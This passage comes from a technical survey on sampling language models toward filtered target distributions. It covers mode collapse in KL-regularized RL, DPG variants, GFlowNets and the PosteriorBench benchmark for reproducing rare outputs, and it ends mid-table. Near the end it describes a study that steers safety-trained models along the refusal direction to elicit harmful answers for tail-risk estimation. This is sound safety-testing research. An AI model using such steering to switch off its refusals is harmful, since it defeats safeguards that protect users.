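The base model's entropy is about 3.1 nats and the filtered model's is about 2.0. As β falls, nearly all of the policy's outputs become valid, but its total variation distance from the filtered model settles near 0.67 and its forward KL rises to about 6.3 nats.

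A bigram model can do much better on both measures. Dymetman searched for the bigram policy closest to the filtered model and found one at a total variation of 0.37. Another has the lowest forward KL possible for a bigram model, 1.02 nats, though only 39% of its outputs are valid.

The same pattern appeared with eight random base models. At 1/β = 50, the trained policies averaged 99.6% valid outputs, a total variation of 0.70 and a forward KL of 5.9 nats. The best bigram policies averaged a total variation of 0.36 and a forward KL of 0.95 nats.

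Total variation first falls, reaching its lowest point when 1/β is between about 2 and 5, because the policy is moving probability from invalid to valid sequences. Forward KL, however, rises throughout because the policy is already neglecting some valid sequences. Someone who checked only total variation at 1/β = 2 would think training was going well.

### What perfect validity costs a bigram model

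A bigram policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the middle token must determine which first token to repeat. Its outputs are therefore all valid only if each middle token always follows the same first token. Since there are three possible middle tokens, such a policy can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences.

The policy therefore has to give up either validity or coverage, and at small β the objective favors validity. One policy scores higher than another whenever its validity advantage exceeds β times its extra KL from the base model. Sequence 000 has a probability of about 0.33 under the filtered model, and so about 0.12 under the base model. A policy that always returns this sequence has a KL of 2.2 nats from the base model and scores 1 − 2.2β. The policy with the lowest forward KL has a validity of 0.39, so it can't score above that. The one-sequence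 policy therefore scores higher at any β below about 0.28, even though it is much further from the filtered model.

Dymetman concludes that lowering β drives a restricted policy toward ever fewer outputs, but the objective and the restriction explain only the collapse to the three sequences 000, 111 and 222. A mix of these in their base-model proportions is also fully valid, and a bigram model can represent it as closely as we like. The three sequences have about 51% of the filtered model's probability, so the mix's total variation distance from that model is 0.49.

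The mix is also ln(0.51/0.33) ≈ 0.44 nats closer to the base model than 000 alone, so it scores higher at every β. At 1/β = 10 it scores about 0.83, while a policy with 97% of its probability on 000 can't score above about 0.80. The table shows that gradient ascent had almost found this mix at 1/β = 5. The final narrowing from three sequences to one is therefore a failure of the optimizer.

| Distribution | Share of 000 | Total variation from the filtered model |
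|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 33% | 0 |
| Three-sequence mix | 65% | 0.49 |
| Trained policy, small β | 99.6% | 0.67 |

### Collapse when the policy can match the target

As a control, Dymetman conditioned the policy's third token on both earlier tokens. This policy can represent any distribution over the 27 sequences, including the target at every β. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman gives no figures for this case.

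In the control, the target is the only distribution with the highest score and the gradients are exact, so the collapse must come from the path the optimizer takes. The optimizer may take this path because the possible gains differ so much in size. At β = 0.01, going from the base model to perfect validity raises J by about 0.65, while going from a model that always outputs 000 to the filtered model raises it by only about 0.01.

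Gradient ascent also widens the gaps between valid outputs while it is removing invalid ones. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable score for each outcome, that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and that there is no KL penalty. For two valid outcomes with probabilities q₁ and q₂, a small step changes log(q₁/q₂) in proportion to

(q₁ − q₂) × (1 − hit rate)

The more common outcome's lead therefore keeps growing as long as the policy produces any invalid text. In the five-outcome case from the first section, the three valid outcomes start in the base model's proportions, 20%, 44% and 36%. By the time the hit rate reaches 99%, their shares of the valid outputs are about 4%, 79% and 17%. All three earn the same reward, so the objective does not favor this change.

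A KL penalty pushes the outputs' shares back toward the base model's proportions, with a strength proportional to β. At small β the push is weak and has to undo a concentration that has already happened. This is consistent with Dymetman's finding that starting from a moderate β helps.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse without removing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that common outcomes receive less reward. This changes the target distribution. Without a KL penalty, each outcome's target probability becomes proportional to its reward, which makes all valid outcomes equally likely. For a user who wants the base model's proportions, this is an error even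 if training works perfectly.

### Whether larger models escape

Deployed models are large networks that can represent far more distributions than a bigram model, so a restriction that matters in the 27-sequence task might not matter for them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the usual contrast between mode-seeking reverse KL and mass-covering forward KL describes models that can't match the target, and that a flexible model will match the target if it fully minimizes either one.

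This weakens the argument from restriction, but it doesn't rule out collapse. Some filtered models, such as the one from the second section that writes logic problems with correct solutions, can't be represented by any practical autoregressive model. And the control case shows that a policy can collapse even when it can represent the target exactly.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a target that should be easy to represent. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and gave it a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers.

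GX-Chen and colleagues attribute such collapses to the target distribution. They write in their revised abstract that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the base model, whatever β is. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the base model.

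However, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so if the base model writes 1 three times as often as 2, a perfect sampler would still return 2 a quarter of the time. The target can explain the collapse only if the base model hardly ever gives a correctly formatted 2. Also, if most runs settled on 1, some presumably settled on 2, and runs with the same base model can't all be matching the same target if they settle on opposite answers. The optimizer therefore looks like the better explanation. Sampling the base model a few thousand times and counting its correctly formatted answers would give the target's ratio and show whether the target could explain the collapse.

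### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues' claims are better supported when rewards differ. In their simulations, a policy chooses one of 100 tokens, so the full target is easy to compute. The policy started with equal probabilities for all tokens, and they trained it for 3,000 steps on batches of 32 samples.

In one simulation, there are two groups of good tokens. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of about −4.05 per token. The second has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The target gives both the same probability when

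β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

The target favors the first group of tokens at larger β and the second at smaller β. As predicted, the trained policies switched from the first group to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. At β = 0.001, a token in the second group is about 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely under the target as one in the first.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about KL penalties. It proves that the best policy gives every output a nonzero probability, and infers that the policy cannot collapse. But an output with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁸ will never be sampled in practice, and Dymetman's collapsed policy also gives all 27 sequences nonzero probability. The proof also covers only the best policy, and training may find a different one.

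GX-Chen and colleagues respond by changing the target. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards of all outputs above a reward threshold to cancel differences in their base-model probabilities, so they are equally likely under the new target. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave both answers nearly equally often and still used the right format. This is useful if we want variety for its own sake, but it doesn't bring the sampler closer to the original target.

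### Training toward the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues defend the filtered model as a training target. They blame the loss of diversity on the divergence that training minimizes, combined with the model's limits. They therefore train with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1.

The paper illustrates the effect without training, using three outcomes of which only the first and third are valid. The base model is almost uniform, so the filtered model gives the outcomes probabilities of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The table compares three candidate samplers.

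| Sampler | Forward KL (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the base model | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

Near α = 1, the divergence is roughly the share of invalid outputs divided by 1 − α, plus a much smaller term for wrong proportions among the valid ones. At α = 0.99, the divergence is about 34 for the first sampler and 10 for the other two. The first sampler covers the valid outcomes perfectly but ranks last because a third of its outputs are invalid. Forward KL has the opposite weakness. It ranks the first sampler best, so a sampler can do well on forward KL and still produce a lot of invalid text.

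This agrees with Dymetman's account of why validity dominates. Dymetman is also a co-author of the paper. The main difference is that Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target and change the divergence, while Dymetman keeps reverse KL and changes β.

### The distributional policy gradient

The distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues tested on the motif tasks, lowers the forward KL without exact samples from the target. In its basic form, the text comes from the sampler q itself:

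1. Draw a text y from q.
2. Compute its weight p*(y)/q(y), estimating Z if necessary.
3. Subtract 1, and change the model's parameters to raise log q(y) in proportion to the result. A negative result lowers log q(y).

Subtracting 1 reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. An error in Z changes the size of the average update but not its direction.

The lopsided sampler from the first section shows how DPG differs from training on reward. It returns outcome 3 with probability 0.88, although the filtered model gives it only 0.36. Outcomes 1 and 2 each have probability 0.05 but should have 0.20 and 0.44. After subtracting 1, the weights are 3, 7.8 and −0.59 for the three valid outcomes, and −1 for both invalid ones. DPG therefore lowers the probability of outcome 3 even though it is valid, whereas a reward for validity alone would be 1 for all three valid outcomes.

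DPG can raise a text's probability only after the sampler has produced that text. When a neglected text does appear, its weight can be large enough to make training unstable. Khalifa and colleagues, who applied DPG to word constraints over GPT-2, drew texts from a separate copy of the model and updated that copy only when the trained model's estimated divergence from the target had fallen. Kruszewski and colleagues instead capped the weight (after subtracting 1) at 10, which avoids keeping a second copy but weakens the correction for the most neglected texts.

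A simpler form of forward-KL training fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of valid base-model outputs. When Khalifa and colleagues used this method to train a model to include the word "amazing", the model began to overfit while many of its outputs still lacked the word. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that DPG keeps drawing new texts instead of reusing a fixed set, and that the share of valid texts grows as the model improves.

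In 2023, Go and colleagues generalized DPG to other divergences. Their method, f-DPG, follows the same steps but replaces the weight with a function of q(y)/p*(y) that depends on the divergence. Reverse KL would penalize invalid text infinitely, so the target has to give such text a small probability. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains on tasks with known target frequencies, smooths sharply peaked targets in this way for reverse KL. It also needs smoothing for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, because the reward derived from that divergence is unbounded even though the divergence itself never exceeds log 2.

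### What the theorem-proving results can separate

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-divergences on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They trained the model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The table includes GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
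|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

With low α, the model can still solve hard theorems given many attempts, while high α makes it more reliable on a single attempt. The model trained using GRPO without a penalty solved 11 fewer theorems within 256 attempts than the starting model. On one theorem, the trained model produced the same proof in all 16 attempts.

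These results show a tradeoff, but they don't show that reverse KL causes the collapse. Without a KL penalty, GRPO's objective has the same value whether a model produces one correct proof or many different ones, so it doesn't specify a target distribution. With β = 0.1, GRPO does minimize a reverse KL, and the number of theorems it proves within 256 attempts differs from forward KL's by only two. The scores also don't measure whether a model produces different correct proofs in the right proportions.

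Kruszewski and colleagues suggest starting training at a low α and raising it gradually, which would help separate the explanations. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained at the high α from the start, the path of training matters. If both end up equally narrow, the more likely cause is the best solution available to the model at that α. We could run the same experiment on the 27-sequence task and measure the exact distance from the target at every step.

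### Adding rejection to a trained sampler

A sampler trained for coverage usually still produces some invalid text, which a checker can reject. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* combines training and rejection in a method called GUARD, which trains a model to approximate the original model restricted to valid outputs, samples from the trained model, and discards every invalid sample. All the remaining outputs are valid, but the checker has to be available during generation.

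Forward KL splits into validity and fidelity terms, so we can work out what rejection would do for Dymetman's policies. The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL has 1.02 nats. Its hit rate of 39% accounts for ln(1/0.39) ≈ 0.94 nats, so rejection would leave about 0.08. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL, so the total variation after rejection would be at most about 0.2. The best bigram policy found without rejection had a total variation of 0.37.

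Rejecting invalid outputs barely helps the collapsed policy, because nearly all of its outputs are already valid. Its forward KL remains at 6.3 nats. A policy meant for use with rejection should therefore have good coverage, even if its hit rate is lower.

Training isn't worthwhile in this task, though. Rejection sampling from the base model is exact and takes about 2.9 draws per valid sequence, compared with 2.6 for the trained policy. Training can save many more draws when valid text is rare. If the text must contain "amazing", rejection sampling from Gemma-2B takes about 435 draws per valid text, while a trained sampler that included the word 40% of the time would take 2.5. We would still have to measure how closely that sampler's valid outputs match the target distribution.

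### Bit strings too long to list

The generative flow networks (GFlowNets) from the bracket tasks avoid one source of collapse because they are trained to produce outputs with probability proportional to reward. In a common test, they generate 120-bit strings. The designer picks a set of hidden strings, called modes, and rewards each output based on its distance from the nearest mode. The roughly 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible strings are too many to list, so papers usually report two indirect scores. One is the number of modes found, where a mode counts as found if the network produces a string close enough to it. The other is the rank correlation between the reward and the network's probability on a set of test strings.

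The number of modes a sampler finds is a poor measure of whether it samples them in the right proportions. Suppose a target has 60 modes, with equal probability around each. A sampler that makes 94.1% of its draws around one mode and 0.1% around each of the others would almost certainly find all 60 in 16,000 draws, but its total variation distance from the target would be at least 0.92.

Rank correlation misses a different kind of error, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Suppose there is a single mode and each bit that differs from it divides the target probability by e. Strings drawn from the target then differ from the mode in 32 bits on average. If each differing bit instead divides the sampler's probability by e², the sampler's strings differ in only 14 bits on average. The target and the sampler rank all strings in the same order, so the rank correlation is perfect,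 but the forward KL is about 9.9 nats.

Shortening the strings to 20 bits would reveal both errors, because we could then list the full target distribution and compute its exact distance from the output distribution of any network whose probabilities we can calculate. But such a short task would no longer test whether the network can find a few modes in an enormous space.

We can also get exact samples at the full length if the distance is the number of differing bits. Suppose there are M modes and a string's tilt is exp(−d/β), where d is its distance from the nearest mode. To draw an exact sample:

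1. Pick one of the M modes at random.
2. Flip each of its bits independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/β)).
3. Compute exp(−d/β) for the distance from the new string to every mode. Keep the string with probability equal to the largest of these values divided by their sum, and otherwise start again.

The first two steps produce each string in proportion to the sum in step 3. The last step replaces that sum with its largest term, which is the tilt we want. With M modes, the largest term is at least 1/M of the sum, so an exact sample takes at most M attempts on average.

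The share of strings kept also gives an estimate of Z. With a uniform base model,

Z = M × [(1 + e^(−1/β))/2]¹²⁰ × the probability of keeping a string

If the network generates strings from left to right, we can compute its probability for each exact sample and use these probabilities to estimate its forward KL. We can also compare how often the network's samples and the exact samples fall nearest to each mode. This would reveal a sampler that finds every mode but visits most of them too rarely.

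## Which methods reproduce a model's rare outputs

Most of the samplers described so far were tested on different tasks, so we can't compare their scores. PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues released in November 2026, tests eleven methods on the same 21 tasks with a real language model. In each task, a method must produce text that the base model rarely writes, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Safety testers have this problem when they want to see what a rare failure would look like before a model is released.

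### Building the 21 tasks

The base model is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, run at temperature 1 without truncated sampling. Xun and colleagues took 20 short English prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, they searched 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens for seven text patterns: an em dash, a Chinese character, the word "ChatGPT", a profanity, the word "goblin", a phrase of the form "it's not X, it's Y", and a word repeated three times in a row.

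Of the 140 prompt-pattern pairs, 108 had at least 500 valid responses, enough to keep the relative error of Z below 5%. For each pattern, the benchmark uses the pairs with the lowest, median and highest Z. Five of these tasks show the range of Z.

| Response must contain | Prompt | Z | Draws per exact sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | Write a wrestling match | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 98,000 |
| Profanity | What does "get sandbagged" mean? | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,800 |
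| "goblin" | Review *The Old Man and the Sea* | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,000 |
| Em dash | Review *The Old Man and the Sea* | 0.025 | 40 |
| Chinese character | Who is the Tokyo Skytree's mascot? | 0.10 | 10 |

Each method takes the base model and the pattern checker and produces one sampler per task. At least 10% of the sampler's outputs must be valid. On the task where valid text is rarest, the method must therefore make valid text 10,000 times as common without changing the proportions among valid texts. On the Chinese-character task, 10.2% of the base model's outputs are already valid, so the method has to change almost nothing.

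As described earlier, scoring uses 250 held-out exact samples, caps forward KL at 50 nats per text, and allows at most two inferences per output. Any sampler that misses the hit-rate threshold gets a forward KL of about 50. Construction cost excludes calls to other models, such as the one that writes candidate prompts, so the figure for prompting is too low.

### Results

Some of the methods require no training. The simplest puts a fixed instruction before the prompt, such as "Mention goblins in the very first sentence of your reply." Prompt selection uses another language model to write many such instructions and keeps one. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations at every token. The vector is the difference between the average activations on responses that show the behavior and on those that avoid it.

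The baseline training method is fine-tuning on exact samples drawn by rejection sampling. The others learn from text they generate during training. They include GFlowNet training, two versions of f-DPG, and GDC, which Khalifa and colleagues used for word constraints. Contrastive twist learning, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the base model fixed and trains a small network to estimate the value function.

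Prompting and steering stop improving after about 10⁵ inferences, while their KL is still high. Fine-tuning on exact samples catches up with them at about 10⁶ inferences and keeps improving. At budgets above 10⁴ inferences, the other training methods have higher forward and reverse KL than fine-tuning, except that GFlowNet training has a lower reverse KL at its largest budget, by less than one standard error.

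The next table averages over all 21 tasks, with three runs on each, at about 5 × 10⁵ inferences.

| Training method | Failed runs (of 63) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Median hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 24% |
| GFlowNet training | 10 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 91% |
| Contrastive twist learning | 6 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 44% |
| GDC | 2 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 29% |
| f-DPG (forward KL) | 19 | 36.4 | 68.1 | 21% |

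Xun and colleagues illustrate the scores with the profanity task on "get sandbagged". In this example, each training method has its largest budget, and prompt selection uses 1,024 candidates.

| Sampler | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 3.1 | 4.3 | 18% |
| GFlowNet training | 9.1 | 2.8 | 88% |
| Contrastive twist learning | 20.3 | 12.1 | 80% |
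| Fixed instruction | 16.3 | 23.1 | 17% |
| Prompt selection, by estimated reverse KL | 25.1 | 25.2 | 28% |
| Steering | 50.0 | 47.3 | 20% |
| GDC | 49.7 | 56.2 | 16% |
| f-DPG (forward KL) | failed | failed | 0.1% |

A forward KL of 3.1 nats means that a typical exact sample is about 22 times less likely under the fine-tuned model, restricted to valid outputs, than under the target. For the selected prompt, the factor is about 80 billion. The base model's rare profane answers are mostly ordinary definitions that contain a swear word, as are the fine-tuned model's. The selected prompt instead produces abuse aimed at the user. Steering produces strings of broken words, although its hit rate is slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's.

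Building the fine-tuned sampler took 3.7 million inferences, about three quarters of which went into finding roughly 160 exact samples. Rejection sampling would have produced about 208 exact samples with the same 3.7 million inferences, so it is the better choice for anyone who needs fewer valid texts than that. Beyond that number, the trained sampler needs far fewer inferences, at about six per valid text instead of 17,800. The selected prompt took 19,000 inferences to find, about as many as one exact sample.

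### Too few valid texts to learn from

At 5 × 10⁵ inferences, every failed run of GFlowNet training, contrastive twist learning, GDC and f-DPG was on a task with Z below 0.01, and most were on the eight tasks with Z below 10⁻⁴. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states more generally that training a model to produce a rare event is also a rare-event problem.

f-DPG skips its updates until it draws its first valid text, and GDC gives every invalid text a weight of zero. In contrastive twist learning, a batch without a valid text provides no information about the behavior. DPG draws new texts as it trains, but this helps only once the model has begun to improve.

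Valid texts are just as scarce for fine-tuning on exact samples, and on the rarest task a budget of 5 × 10⁵ yields only about four. Fine-tuning probably still passes the hit-rate threshold because it trains on those few texts repeatedly, while f-DPG and GDC use each one once. Passing this way doesn't make the sampler faithful to the target distribution. Xun and colleagues also lowered the threshold from 10% to 1%, which let them submit earlier versions of each model. The forward KL of fine-tuning fell from 10.0 to 4.6 nats and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4. More than half of its error at this budget therefore came from training the model further to reach a 10% hit rate.

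Few of the other methods' failed runs passed at the lower threshold, because most samplers that still failed produced no valid text in 1,024 outputs. The exception was f-DPG, whose failures fell from 19 to 7.

The failures might also come from the rule for choosing which saved version of a model to submit, because Xun and colleagues replaced each method's original rule with their own. They compared the new rule with the original ones on 12 of the tasks, and it did better or about equally well for every method. With GFlowNet training, for example, it cut the reverse KL from 58 to 14 nats. Every run that failed under the new rule also failed under the original one.

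### Why steering fails on some behaviors

An output's rarity does not predict whether steering fails. Across all 108 pairs, steering always met the hit-rate threshold for em dashes, Chinese characters, profanity and repeated words, and never met it for "ChatGPT", "goblin" and "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups include pairs with Z from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻². Of the benchmark's own 21 tasks, steering passed 12 in every run and failed the other nine in every run. Those nine failures add 21 nats to its average forward KL.

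A larger budget doesn't help much with a problem like this. If adding one vector can't produce the word "goblin" in 10% of responses at any layer or strength the method tries, testing the same settings on more responses won't change that.

### Three changes that bring a sampler closer

**Choosing candidates by estimated reverse KL.** Someone with 1,024 candidate prompts has no exact samples to score them against. The benchmark's best selection rule needs none. It draws 16 responses with each prompt and computes

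log(hit rate) + average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the valid responses

On average, the second term is log Z − log(hit rate) − KL(q_S || p*), where q_S is the distribution of the prompt's valid outputs. The sum therefore estimates log Z minus the reverse KL. Since log Z is the same for every prompt, the prompt with the lowest reverse KL gets the highest score. In the five-outcome case, the leaky sampler scores about −0.69 and the lopsided one −1.33, although the lopsided one has the higher hit rate. The full version also pulls the scores of prompts with few valid responses toward the average, so that a prompt can't get the highest score from one or two lucky responses.

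On the em-dash task in the table, choosing by hit rate selected a prompt to use dashes as section markers. Its hit rate was 99% and its forward KL was 23.0 nats. Choosing by estimated reverse KL selected a prompt to use dashes inside normal prose. Its hit rate was 17% and its forward KL was 11.2 nats.

**Mixing prompts.** Reverse KL can't detect valid texts that a prompt never produces. A mixture of prompts, which picks one at random for each response, covers more of these texts. If a prompt has weight w in the mixture, the mixture produces each of that prompt's texts at least w times as often as the prompt alone does. With 16 equal weights, mixing therefore lowers a text's log-probability by at most log 16 ≈ 2.8 nats, while the penalty for a text that one prompt misses can reach the cap of 50 nats. On the profanity task, a mixture of up to 16 prompts lowered the forward KL from 25.1 to 14.2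 nats and the reverse KL from 25.2 to 22.5. On average, mixing lowered the forward KL but left the reverse KL about the same.

**Interpolating with the base model.** This method generates the first L tokens from a weighted average of the sampler's and the base model's next-token probabilities, with weight α on the base model's. The base model alone generates the rest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this for steered models. Xun and colleagues applied it more widely, and it lowered both KL divergences for every method they tried it on.

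One reason is that it limits how badly the sampler can neglect a text. The combined sampler gives every text at least α^L times its base probability, so

forward KL on valid outputs ≤ L log(1/α) + log(hit rate/Z)

With α = 0.5, L = 4 and a hit rate of 10%, the limit on the profanity task is 2.8 + 7.5 = 10.3 nats, well below the selected prompt's 25.1. However, giving the base model this much weight may push the hit rate below 10%.

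The other reason is that once the required word has appeared, the text is valid whatever follows, so the value function V* is 1 and the target's next-token probabilities are the same as the base model's. A model instructed to swear tends to keep swearing, and switching back to the base model at that point stops this.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also interpolate between a model and a less safe variant, but they average the logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. This doesn't give the same guarantee, because if the variant makes a token extremely unlikely, the combination can too.

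### What the design favors

PosteriorBench labels each response only as valid or invalid. At Z = 10⁻⁵, a method's first thousand responses will almost certainly all be invalid, so the labels won't help it choose which ones to imitate. A graded score, such as a classifier's probability that a text is toxic, would still rank those responses, and the method could start by imitating the highest-scoring ones.

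Several methods were built for tasks with a good score to follow. Zhao and colleagues used a toxicity classifier's probability as the tilt partly because it gives a smoother signal than a threshold. The benchmark uses yes-or-no labels, so it excludes Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, which trains toward texts with progressively higher scores and can't run on such labels. The benchmark's results therefore don't show how these methods would do with a good score.

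Xun and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that most behaviors of interest don't come in degrees. An agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't, and someone would have to design a new graded score for each behavior. I find this persuasive for agents but less so for the benchmark's own patterns. The base model gives some probability to starting the word "goblin" at every position in a response, even if the word never appears. A method could use those probabilities as a graded signal without an outside classifier.

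Two other choices affect the comparison. Contrastive twist learning was meant to supply value estimates for SMC, but the benchmark has to compute q(y), so it tests the method one text at a time, without resampling. Fine-tuning on exact samples was also tuned more freely than the older methods. Because it has no published recipe, Xun and colleagues took its best setting from a wide grid, while they kept the older methods' published settings unless a change was clearly better.

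Zhao and colleagues made a different recommendation based on their own tests. On infilling, where each exact sample takes one draw, training on exact samples with DPG gave a forward KL of 4.9 nats, compared with 8.9 for contrastive twist learning. On toxic stories, without exact samples, DPG was only 0.05 nats worse than contrastive twist learning. They concluded that DPG may be preferable when exact samples are available, and contrastive twist learning when they are not. In PosteriorBench, exact samples are available but take a lot of computation to obtain, and using them still works better than contrastive twist learning with yes-or-no labels.

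### Estimating how rare an output is

Testers often want to know Z, the probability of the behavior. Importance sampling can estimate it using draws from a sampler that shows the behavior more often. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the estimate needs about exp(forward KL)/(hit rate) draws, where the forward KL is that of the valid outputs. On the profanity task, that is about 120 draws for the fine-tuned model and 290 billion for the selected prompt.

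Xun and colleagues estimated Z from 960 draws of each sampler. The best prompt methods gave estimates that were off by 3 to 4.5 nats on average, a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by 1.4 nats, a factor of four. Samplers that needed more than 960 draws mostly underestimated Z, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

Angell and colleagues report much better results with steering. They asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 draws per question. Sampling from steered versions of the models, interpolated with the originals, matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

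If 500 draws are enough, the forward KL is at most about 6 nats by the same rule, far below the KL that steering reached on the profanity task. Angell and colleagues steered along the direction that separates questions a model refuses from questions it answers. Refusal may be unusually easy to switch off with one vector, which may explain the difference.

The reference values in their check come from 10,000 plain draws, and the check leaves out questions with no harmful answer among those draws. A question whose true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁵ would be left out 90% of the time, and otherwise its reference value would be at least ten times too high. The check therefore can't confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴, and the paper reports some as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

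*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to write all the text instead of building a new sampler. At intervals, the method sorts the unfinished texts into bins by how promising they look, then copies texts in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a share of its bin's total weight, so the estimate of Z is unbiased regardless of how good the bins are. The method assigns bins using the model's internal activations early in the text and a graded score later.

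One test estimated the probability of a highly toxic story, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, using 14,336 texts per run. The average estimate of the best versions was within 5% of the reference, compared with 10% for twisted SMC and 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Those percentages mean little, because the reference was estimated from about 13 toxic stories in a million draws and has a relative error of about 28%.

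The spread between runs is more informative. Plain sampling with 14,336 draws has a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵.

| Method | Standard deviation | Plain draws that one text replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best bins | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, graded score only | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |
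| Twisted SMC | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues report the last column only for their own method, but the same formula applies to the other two methods. On this prompt, both did worse than plain sampling with the same number of texts. The best bins only doubled the value of each text, and poor bins reduced it.

Splitting methods depend even more directly on a graded score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each the chance of reaching the next score level from the one before. For example, six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of one in a million. The paper uses this method to estimate how often random inputs trigger a particular output, rather than how often one prompt does.

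A sampler built for one event can also fail when the event's definition changes. Liu and colleagues generated stories for a strict toxicity threshold, then reused those stories to estimate the probability of passing a looser one, which was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Twisted SMC underestimated this probability by 61% and Angell and colleagues' method by 58%, because both samplers had concentrated on text that met the strict threshold. Weighted ensemble sampling with activation-based bins was off by about 1% to 2%.

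## Whether the findings hold for open-ended generation

PosteriorBench uses a real language model, but its responses stop at 50 tokens and a text search determines which ones are valid. Most people want longer text that is harder to check, such as a working program or an essay. Whether results on the exact tasks are relevant to such text depends on three separate questions: whether a failure seen on an exact task recurs on real text, whether the methods rank in the same order, and whether a sampler closer to its target is more useful.

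Some failures from the synthetic tasks clearly recur in open-ended generation. Masked decoding picks wrong function names in code for the same reason that it returns 00000 too often in the 17-string grammar. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of proofs a model writes, as it narrowed the outputs in Dymetman's 27-sequence task. There is less evidence on order and usefulness, and it is more mixed.

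### Larger models

Xun and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, two open models more than 30 times the size of the model in the main tests. They used a single prompt, "How to excel in life without being genetically gifted?", and two text patterns per model. They tried only prompting and steering because training models of this size takes a lot of compute.

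| Model | Response must contain | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Chinese character | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3.8-27B | "it's not X, it's Y" | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Em dash | 2.8 × 10⁻² |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Chinese character | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

Every method still had a high KL. Choosing a prompt by estimated reverse KL still worked best, and interpolating with the base model still lowered both divergences, except in one setting where a run fell just below the hit-rate threshold.

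However, steering beats a fixed instruction on average on Gemma, while the fixed instruction does better on the small model and on Qwen3.8-27B. The choice of patterns probably explains the difference. On the small model, steering always passed the hit-rate threshold for both patterns tested on Gemma, but never for "it's not X, it's Y", one of the two tested on Qwen.

When the prompt and the pattern stay the same, so does the order. These are the reverse KLs for Chinese characters, in nats:

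| Model | Steering | Fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.9 | 23.9 |
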